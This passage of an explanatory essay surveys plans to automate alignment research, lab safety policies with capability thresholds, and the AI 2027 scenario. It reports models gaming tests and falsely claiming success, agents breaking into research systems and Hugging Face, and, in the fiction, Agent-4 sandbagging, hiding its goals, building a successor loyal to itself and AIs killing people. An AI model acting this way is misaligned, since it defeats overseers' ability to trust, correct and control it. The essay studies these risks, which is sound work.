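Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the main objection to this plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a machine able to solve a problem that has defeated human researchers would be intelligent enough to be dangerous if its aims were wrong, so its makers would have to align it before it could help them with alignment. The makers also could not rely on checking its answer, since people who don't know how to align a superintelligence are poorly placed to recognise a correct method. Good's proviso that the machine be docile is circular in the same way.

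Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that weaker systems could help with narrower work, such as studying what happens inside a model, but did not expect this to be enough. Soares has also argued that some necessary research may be very hard to speed up, however many assistants work on it.

Part of the objection holds even if the helper has no hidden aims. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they outline, Agent N and human researchers together estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, they deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues worry that everyone may sincerely agree on an estimate that is badly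 wrong.

The paper distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Researchers who make models more capable mostly have crisp measures of success. Alignment researchers cannot test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and must judge how much the results prove. Human judgement on such questions may be systematically wrong. One of the paper's examples is nineteenth-century physicists' belief in an aether that carried light. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but designers who wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe might not get the chance to correct their mistake.

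People make such errors on their own, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in machine research would be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those the judges miss. Agents will also make some mistakes that no person would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. At later stages, people may be unable to understand the arguments.

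Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose five tests would each miss a scheming model one time in five. If the tests are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 5 percent chance that they share a mistaken assumption that makes all of them fail, they all miss it about once in 20 cases. The overall assessment can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 150 even if each test is exactly as reliable as its designers claim. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

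Current models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and later paused some training while it strengthened its controls.

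### Replies to the objection

Leike replies that the first helper needs much less alignment than a superintelligence does. An assistant that runs experiments in an isolated computer has few ways to do harm, and people can check much of its work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this position in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, which Bowkis and colleagues drew on for their outline. He separated empirical alignment research, whose results people can test by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can judge mainly by argument. He proposed automating the empirical part first and using the results to detect scheming and improve supervision. People would then be better prepared to supervise machines that do conceptual work. He thought the plan could succeed but could also fail, partly because developers might not allow it enough time.

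A human-equivalent helper may not pose the same problems as a superintelligent machine, which is more likely to scheme, better at interfering with test evidence, and harder for people to supervise. This supports Carlsmith's choice to align an early helper first. It also partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because the first helper does not have to solve the whole problem if each helper is good enough to prepare the next.

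But the reply works only if errors do not accumulate from one helper to the next. The 2023 chess experiment shows that small steps can preserve more of a supervisor's intention than one large step. It also shows some loss at every step, and the small steps brought no benefit on human preferences. Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies for the stages at which people can no longer follow the arguments, but neither is ready. Developers can train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that good judgement carries over to other tasks, an effect that Burns and colleagues tried to measure. Or they can break a hard question into parts that people can judge, perhaps by having two AI systems debate it. Existing methods of that kind have no good way to combine answers that share errors.

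People already check only a small part of the work. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A program screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another program flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, from which about 50 cases reached a person. The screening may be good, but human review depends on machines choosing the right cases.

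### What laboratories can test before they delegate

Developers can test several parts of the plan on existing systems. They can repeat the weak-to-strong experiment with newer models and with tasks closer to alignment research. They can deliberately train a hidden fault into a model and see whether an automated researcher finds it without being told, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. They can also plant errors in a safety assessment and count how many the reviewers find. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict, from one generation of models, which faults will appear in the next. Developers could check its predictions against existing generations.

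All these tests use questions to which someone knows the answer. They can show that a method is bad, and a method that passes many of them deserves more trust than an untested one. But neither a high PGR in 2023 nor ten reduced faults in 2026 is direct evidence that an automated researcher will correctly judge a machine beyond human understanding, because neither that researcher nor that machine exists.

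When people should hand over the work is also poorly defined. In the outline by Bowkis and colleagues, the handover comes once agents outperform people at all relevant alignment tasks. Because machine abilities develop unevenly, agents will probably be far better than people at running experiments before they are as good at judging what the experiments prove. During that period, agents are likely to produce most of the evidence while people remain responsible for the conclusion. OpenAI specified a task length for its intern but has published no comparable test for the researcher it wants by March 2028. In September 2026, it wrote of the route from there to systems that improve themselves without people, "We do not yet know how to safely get all the way".

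## Capability levels in the laboratories' safety policies

AI developers need rules for more capable models before they build them. In 2023 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a scheme of capability levels based on what a system can do, regardless of how it works. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined every level up to superintelligence, but the company's later safety plan stops one level short of it. Anthropic left its higher levels undefined and promised to define each one before reaching it. OpenAI defined its top level at the outset and first placed a model there in September 2026.

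### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate a system by comparing it with adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, compares it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. They rate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, separately from general ones:

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
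|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

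Levels 2 and 3 correspond roughly to human-equivalent AI. Level 5 covers everything beyond the best people, so the scale does not separate slightly from profoundly transhuman AI. A machine whose proofs are slightly better than any mathematician's and a machine whose proofs nobody can follow both outperform 100 percent of people. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might also do things people cannot do at all, such as communicate with animals. Percentiles cannot measure such abilities, because there are no skilled adults to compare the machine with.

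A general system has to reach a level on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues did not specify the share, though they expected it to be very high but less than 100 percent. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 40th percentile on the rest. If "most" means more than half, the system is at Level 4. If it means 90 percent, the system is only at Level 1, because Level 2 requires the 50th percentile and the system falls short of that on 40 tasks. For systems as uneven as current models, the required share of tasks can matter more than the percentiles.

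They also proposed no benchmark, because they thought choosing the tasks was very complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. Google researchers were still working on the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which describes a lack of empirical grounding and offers a taxonomy of human cognition as a basis for tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so revision is left to discretion.

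Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works independently. A developer can therefore aim for a Level 4 system but use it only as a consultant.

### Why the safety plan stops at Level 4

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from a Level 4 system. The company would train the model to pursue the intended goal, with AI systems pointing out flaws in its work that a human judge might miss. In case that fails, the company would treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal, monitoring it and limiting its access to other systems.

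Shah and colleagues left superintelligence for later because of what they call the evidence dilemma. Developers have to prevent severe harms before anyone has seen them, but precautions based on little evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or even counterproductive. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare for the dangers they can foresee and wait for more evidence about the others. A superintelligence would probably have dangerous abilities that nobody has considered yet, so they had nothing definite to prepare for.

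Waiting for evidence of a danger is safe only if the evidence comes first. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general abilities will not make large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. They can tolerate some surprises, such as a sudden improvement at one narrow skill, but the model must not go from incapable to reliable in a single step. Surprises also must not be frequent or affect all its abilities at once. As evidence, they note that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying hard to improve, and that performance on narrow AI tasks has almost never gone from chance to above 90 percent in one round of scaling.

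The assumption concerns how abilities rise with inputs, not how fast inputs grow. Suppose researchers need a year to develop protections for each tenfold increase in inputs. If inputs grow tenfold every two years, they finish a year early. If AI systems take over AI research and inputs grow tenfold in three months, the protections will be nine months late, even though abilities may still rise smoothly with inputs. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem and expect AI to speed up safety research as well, but they admit that in the longer term it is hard to predict whether safety or capabilities research will benefit more.

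Yudkowsky asked whether AI research would sustain its own acceleration but could not estimate the answer. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. Growth then keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For computer chess, which had the best data, the estimate was 0.83. Doubling research effort then multiplies efficiency by 2^0.83, or about 1.8, slightly less than the doubling needed to keep growth from slowing.

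But the standard error for chess was 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and new hardware, which makes growth look too slow. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible and that developers should prepare for it.

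If anyone does build superintelligence, they expect aligned AI systems to align their successors, much as in Leike's plan. An aligned model would try its best at this. Monitoring can prevent a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but it cannot make the model do good research, and the model's sabotage might be hard to detect. A Level 4 model that causes no harm only because people watch it closely would therefore satisfy the safety plan but would be a bad choice to design Level 5.

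The evidence for setting a danger aside can also change quickly. Shah and colleagues set aside "goal drift", in which a model forms new concepts while in use and its goals change as a result. They thought AI was still much too weak at learning new skills during use, and pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. By July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. The score does not show that goal drift has become a danger, because a model can solve puzzles without revising its goals. But Shah and colleagues had asked developers to keep watching AI's ability to learn new skills, and within fifteen months one of their reasons for setting goal drift aside had weakened.

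### Anthropic's blank levels

Anthropic modelled the levels in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) on the American biosafety standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions they require. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

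Anthropic gave a detailed test for this last ability. The model attempts tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries. If it passes half the tasks, it reaches the threshold. Anthropic deliberately made the test sensitive, so a model that succeeds on only 10 percent of its tries at a task has about a 65 percent chance of passing it.

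Anthropic also planned for models that improve between tests. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and it set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective computing power of the dangerous level. A model just below the threshold at one test would have at most four times as much effective computing power by the next, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

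Anthropic had not yet defined the capabilities and tests for ASL-4, but promised to do so before it trained its first ASL-3 model. It would define those for ASL-5 before it trained its first ASL-4 model, and so on. Its main reason for waiting was that the highest biosafety levels deal with germs that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs deal with systems that nobody has built. It wrote that definitions of all the levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", and compared the work to building an aeroplane while flying it.

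Anthropic published a guess that an ASL-4 model might become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or greatly help a malicious AI project. Anthropic summarised this as being better than the best people in some key areas but not all. Such a model would be slightly transhuman in those areas, at least as long as people could check its work. Anthropic also warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model might hide its abilities during tests. Anthropic did not try to define higher levels.

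IAPS's *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy* criticises the tentative ASL-4 misuse threshold for comparing the risk from AI with the risk from other sources. The risk from other sources is uncertain and may change, so a model could cross the threshold without changing. An absolute limit on risk would avoid this problem, although someone would still have to estimate the risk.

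Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level, so leaving levels undefined did not make the policy weak. It would not resume training until it had defined that level and put the required containment measures in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

### What became of Anthropic's promise

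Anthropic restructured its policy in October 2024. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the new version set "capability thresholds" for particular abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or doing AI research autonomously. A model that reached a threshold needed stronger safeguards, and the ASL numbers now described the safeguards.

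Separate thresholds suit models with uneven abilities, since a model can need strict protection against one kind of misuse and little against another. But they make it hard to apply Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each capability level before its models reached the level below, because there is no longer a single ASL-4 model to define.

Anthropic issued two more versions in 2025, which took effect six weeks apart. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

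The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic rewrote the policy around roadmaps for its safety work and reports on risk. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this change is that, as Shah and colleagues note, one developer's restraint may not accomplish much if a less cautious developer races ahead. But a developer that has not defined its levels depends on the pause more than one that has. If Anthropic stops when it reaches an undefined level, it has time to write the definition, whereas if it continues, it has no rule for the model it is building.

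### The wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, well before any of its models approached its top risk level. As *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains, the company scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, influence on users' beliefs, and autonomy. Critical generally meant superhuman ability.

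In cybersecurity, OpenAI said a model could reach Critical in two ways. One was to find "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to the people who could fix them) of every severity "across all software projects" and turn them into working attacks without human help. The other was to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought that the Critical thresholds seemed too high and that a mistake there could be fatal.

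OpenAI revised the wording in April 2025. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the model has to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than in all software. The condition about new attack strategies stayed the same. The 2025 wording is easier to satisfy, so it triggers OpenAI's strictest precautions sooner. It is also easier to test, because a team can try a model on several well-protected systems but not on every piece of software.

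In 2025 OpenAI also changed two of the four areas in its 2023 framework, before any model had reached Critical in any of them. It removed influence on beliefs. It divided autonomy into three parts and kept thresholds only for self-improvement. It moved the other two, acting for long periods without direction and surviving independently, to a list for further research because it thought it did not yet understand their dangers well enough.

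### How Astra reached Critical

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach High, the level below Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. Six months later, an unreleased model called Astra did unexpectedly well in tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

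OpenAI announced the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

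These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but deciding whether they meet the threshold takes interpretation. The threshold requires "many" critical systems, and the published examples concern a browser, an operating system and V8. OpenAI had to decide what counts as a critical system, whether success on these examples showed that Astra could do the same to many others, and whether Astra's attacks covered flaws "of all severity levels". It gave no number for any of these, and said it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole.

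OpenAI would have faced an even harder decision under the 2023 wording. No set of tests could have shown that Astra can attack all software, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the condition about new attack strategies. But OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns finding and exploiting flaws, so it could have argued that Astra fell short of Critical.

The early definition was still useful. OpenAI's staff knew what to look for, and they could act on their results within a day because they did not first have to agree on what would be dangerous. The definition also made it harder to treat Astra as an ordinary product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) confirms that no model had received the designation before. The designation delayed and restricted a product OpenAI wanted to sell, though a company can also benefit from announcing that its model has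 unprecedented abilities.

### The precautions that OpenAI had not specified

OpenAI defined the Critical threshold early but left the precautions for later. Its 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This requirement resembles Anthropic's original rule for levels not yet specified.

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped only part of the work. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening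 its safeguards, so the threshold alone does not explain the pauses. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that Astra was at Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. A strict reader could argue that "cannot rule out" should have been enough to halt all development. OpenAI could answer that the framework requires a halt at Critical, and that it had not yet established that Astra had reached that level. The text supports OpenAI's reading, but a rule that applies only after weeks of confirmation gives little protection in the meantime.

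In OpenAI's published tests of the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate programs to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, the older model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of cases when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI's framework set no required score, so the company judged whether the results were good enough after seeing them.

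### When to write the definition

Commercial pressure could have affected the safeguards more than the threshold. OpenAI last changed the cybersecurity threshold in April 2025, making it easier to reach, when it said none of its models could yet pose severe risks in that area. But it decided which safeguards were sufficient in the weeks before a planned release, without a standard fixed in advance. The timing does not show that OpenAI decided wrongly, since some of the protections Astra needed could be learned only from experience with it.

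Anthropic's reasons for waiting are also sound. OpenAI's definition with the phrase "all software projects", for example, lasted only sixteen months. Developers can best revise such a definition after they have learned something from weaker models but before they have a model near the threshold, as OpenAI did in 2025. Anthropic aimed for the same interval when it promised to work one level ahead, but the interval can be short. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months.

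The time may be shortest for self-improvement, the ability most likely to take developers from one stage to the next. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but gives no test for that. A model also reaches Critical by a measurable criterion if it makes progress equal to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. If confirming this took three months, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models by then. The company calls this measure a lagging indicator, and a halt at that point would come too late to control the early models in the series.

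Outside evaluators could reduce the conflict of interest under any of these schemes. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but under the 2025 framework its own leadership approves or rejects the safety group's recommendations, overseen by a board committee. An outside evaluator would have no stake in the model's release when deciding whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" systems. It would still need a definition, and one written for weaker models would be usable only until a new model exposed a fault in the wording.

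## AI 2027: a detailed description of superhuman systems written in advance

The laboratories' safety policies defined abilities that would trigger stricter rules, but did not describe what happens when machines with those abilities start to build their successors. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is an attempt to describe this month by month, through a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems go from coding assistants to superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

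AI 2027 is a forecast, not a design target, but like a design it had to specify what each machine can do, how it works and what goals it has. That makes it a good test of whether detailed descriptions of superhuman systems are worth writing.

### Four milestones in nine months

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define each milestone in the story and give it a "progress multiplier", which measures how much AI speeds up research on AI software. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The last column of the table gives their median guess of how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI or extra hardware.

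| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best engineer at the coding part of AI research, at 30 times the speed. The company can run 30 copies per human researcher on 5% of its computing power. | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, unless the coder already meets the next definition |
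| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional at every intellectual task by twice as much as that person exceeds the median professional | December 2027 | 2,000 | None |

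"Twice as much" refers to ratios, so if the best researcher is worth three median ones, a superintelligent AI researcher is worth nine (three squared) of the best.

The superhuman coder belongs near the human-equivalent stage. It is far ahead of people at programming, but people still choose most of the experiments. The superhuman AI researcher is only as good as the best human researcher, but it is faster and runs in greater numbers, like Vinge's weak superhumanity. The third milestone is a system that is at least slightly transhuman in one field, and the fourth extends this to every field.

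Neither of the last two definitions depends on whether people can check the machine's work, an ability they lose early in the story. By April 2027, people need several days to check what a superhuman coder does in one. By September, they can barely follow its successor. OpenBrain therefore has a profoundly transhuman machine about three months before it has one that meets AI 2027's definition of superintelligence.

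### From trend lines to guesses

The authors based the story up to the end of 2026 mainly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For coding they used METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and wrote the story again.

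AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows". From 2027 the speed of progress depends on how much AI helps with AI research, which nobody has measured for long. AI 2027 says that going from a machine that can do most of a research engineer's job to one that surpasses everyone at everything could take five times as long as in the story, or a fifth as long.

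To estimate the multiplier for a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways cheap, fast coding would help. For example, a company could give all its computing power to one project at a time (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and waste less computing (1.2 to 2). The full list gave a combined gain of 5.8, which they lowered to 5 and described as "just a guess".

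The same method gave 417 for the next milestone. The forecasters thought this "feels too high" and relied instead on two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24. One survey asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best. Without better data, it is reasonable to reject a result because it looks wrong, but a calculation used this way can't do much to correct the forecasters' intuitions.

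The 19 years in the table also come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need 10 years of research to build a machine equal to OpenBrain's median researcher, and 5 more to match the best one. The total rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away in ratio terms, so the total is multiplied by 1.5², or 2.25, which gives about 34 years. Subtracting the first 15 leaves 19. If they had guessed 10 years instead of 5 for the second step, the same formula would have given 60 years instead of 19.

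AI assistance then shortens the research time. Nineteen years of research takes about nine months at a multiplier of 25 and about four weeks at 250. The multiplier rises as the research proceeds, and a simulation put the median duration at about four months.

The supplement to AI 2027 gives an 80 percent range of 2.4 to a million years for humans working without AI to complete the last step to superintelligence. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. The story gives only one date, December 2027, just as it does for a product release in 2025, so a reader who skips the supplement doesn't see how uncertain the forecast is.

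### Agent-4 designs Agent-5

OpenBrain follows the plan that Leike and Sutskever announced at OpenAI in 2023, which is to align Agent-3, its superhuman coder, check that this worked, and then use Agent-3 to align the next model. The alignment partly works. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone, but it has learned to do what looks good to its makers. The verification is inconclusive, because Agent-3 would behave the same way in tests if it were only waiting for an opportunity, but OpenBrain uses it to align the next model anyway.

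By this time the models reason by passing long lists of numbers, rather than words, from one step of thought to the next. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese", and people have to ask a model to translate it. Agent-3 supervises its successor, Agent-4, but cannot read Agent-4's neuralese either. Agent-4's goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it secretly does worse than it can on work that might expose these goals.

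The company finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been devoting some of its thinking to doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In AI 2027's "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

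Agent-4 now has its own alignment problem, because it wants Agent-5 to serve it. Its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, but its drives conflict and it isn't sure which are its real goals. It postpones that question and builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations. Agent-5 then persuades the company and the government to give it more authority, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

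Much of AI 2027 would help someone planning a real project. It names a goal that a superhuman system might acquire, explains how training could produce that goal, and describes tests that might reveal it. It says much less about how Agent-4 designs its successor. Agent-4 learns to understand very small neural networks, extracts their algorithms, finds methods that also work on large networks, and applies those methods to itself. Most of the difficulty is in finding methods that work on large networks, and the scenario gives only the result of that step. Anyone who knew the method could use it today. AI 2027 acknowledges that forecasting at this point means trying to "predict the chess moves of a player who is much better than us".

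### Grading the first year

The authors wanted readers to be able to check their predictions later. On 12 February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the story:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
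| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader | Leading American companies 0 to 2 months apart |

The overall figure is an average by category, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected and would otherwise dominate the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent instead.

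At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The AI 2027 team judged most of their predictions without numbers to be on pace. These grades are weaker evidence because they graded their own work and some of the statements were already true when they published them, as they point out.

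The research speed-up matters most for the rest of the story, but it is also the least reliable measurement. Progress on it scored poorly, though one of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting point. AI 2027 was written before METR published its trial, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a reply to readers at AI Futures Project, the graders say they wish they had better estimates. A mistake in estimating the speed-up has little effect on the story's account of 2025 but a large effect on 2027, when everything else depends on it.

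Accurate early predictions also can't settle disagreements about the later ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level machines will arrive, because they interpret the benchmarks differently. Nobody can test the prediction that Agent-4 would betray its makers unless someone builds a machine much like it.

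### Errors in the timelines model

Outsiders found faults in the mathematics as well. The best-known critique came from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, who concentrated on the model behind the superhuman coder's arrival. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total time for all the doublings is

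4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it started. Suppose the target is a task of 2,000 hours, about a working year. A system that starts at one hour needs 11 doublings, while one that starts at one minute needs 17. If every doubling takes four months, the second system reaches the target two years after the first. If the doublings shrink by 10 percent, it reaches the target only six months after the first. The assumption about acceleration therefore affects the date much more than the current ability of AI systems does.

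In AXRP episode 50 (2026), Lifland said the team had set the 0.9 figure crudely, because it seemed about right. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend and on what its levels mean. METR's time horizon had come closest, but he thought its set of tasks was basically saturated. Forecasters may therefore lose their best measure of the early part of the scenario just before the later part begins.

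Lifland accepted some of titotal's specific objections and changed the model, but he rejected the claim that such work has little value. He also said the team had wrongly assumed that if AI doubles the speed at which researchers work, software improves twice as fast. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Near the limit of what software can do, even speeding up research a million times would produce very little improvement.

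The team's replacement model has two main numbers, β and M. Making software ten times as efficient takes 10^β times as much accumulated research. The better software makes the AI a better researcher, which multiplies its research output by 10^M. If β is 2 and M is 1.5, the next tenfold gain takes 100 times as much research, but output rises only 32-fold, so progress slows. If M is 2.5, output rises 316-fold and progress speeds up. The threshold is M = β, which corresponds to k = 1 in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. The team estimates M partly from surveys, because nobody has published measurements of how fast AI improves at choosing experiments.

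The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on 31 December, puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to about 2030, though Kokotajlo still gave it a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's median was 2035. He said progress since those estimates might bring both dates forward a little.

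### What each detail costs

Each detail added to a forecast makes it less likely that the whole forecast is right. Suppose a forecast contains ten details, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

*AI 2027* has far more than ten details, and some are much less than 80 percent likely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that machines would acquire the goals they have in the story. If that chance is 15 percent and ten other details each have an 80 percent chance, the combined probability is 1.6 percent.

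Yet details tend to make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second event is less likely, because it includes the first, but the second group gave it a higher probability on average. Readers of *AI 2027* were exposed to the same effect, and Lifland says many of them focused on the exact year in its title. The authors had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later, and in November 2025 they added a note saying so.

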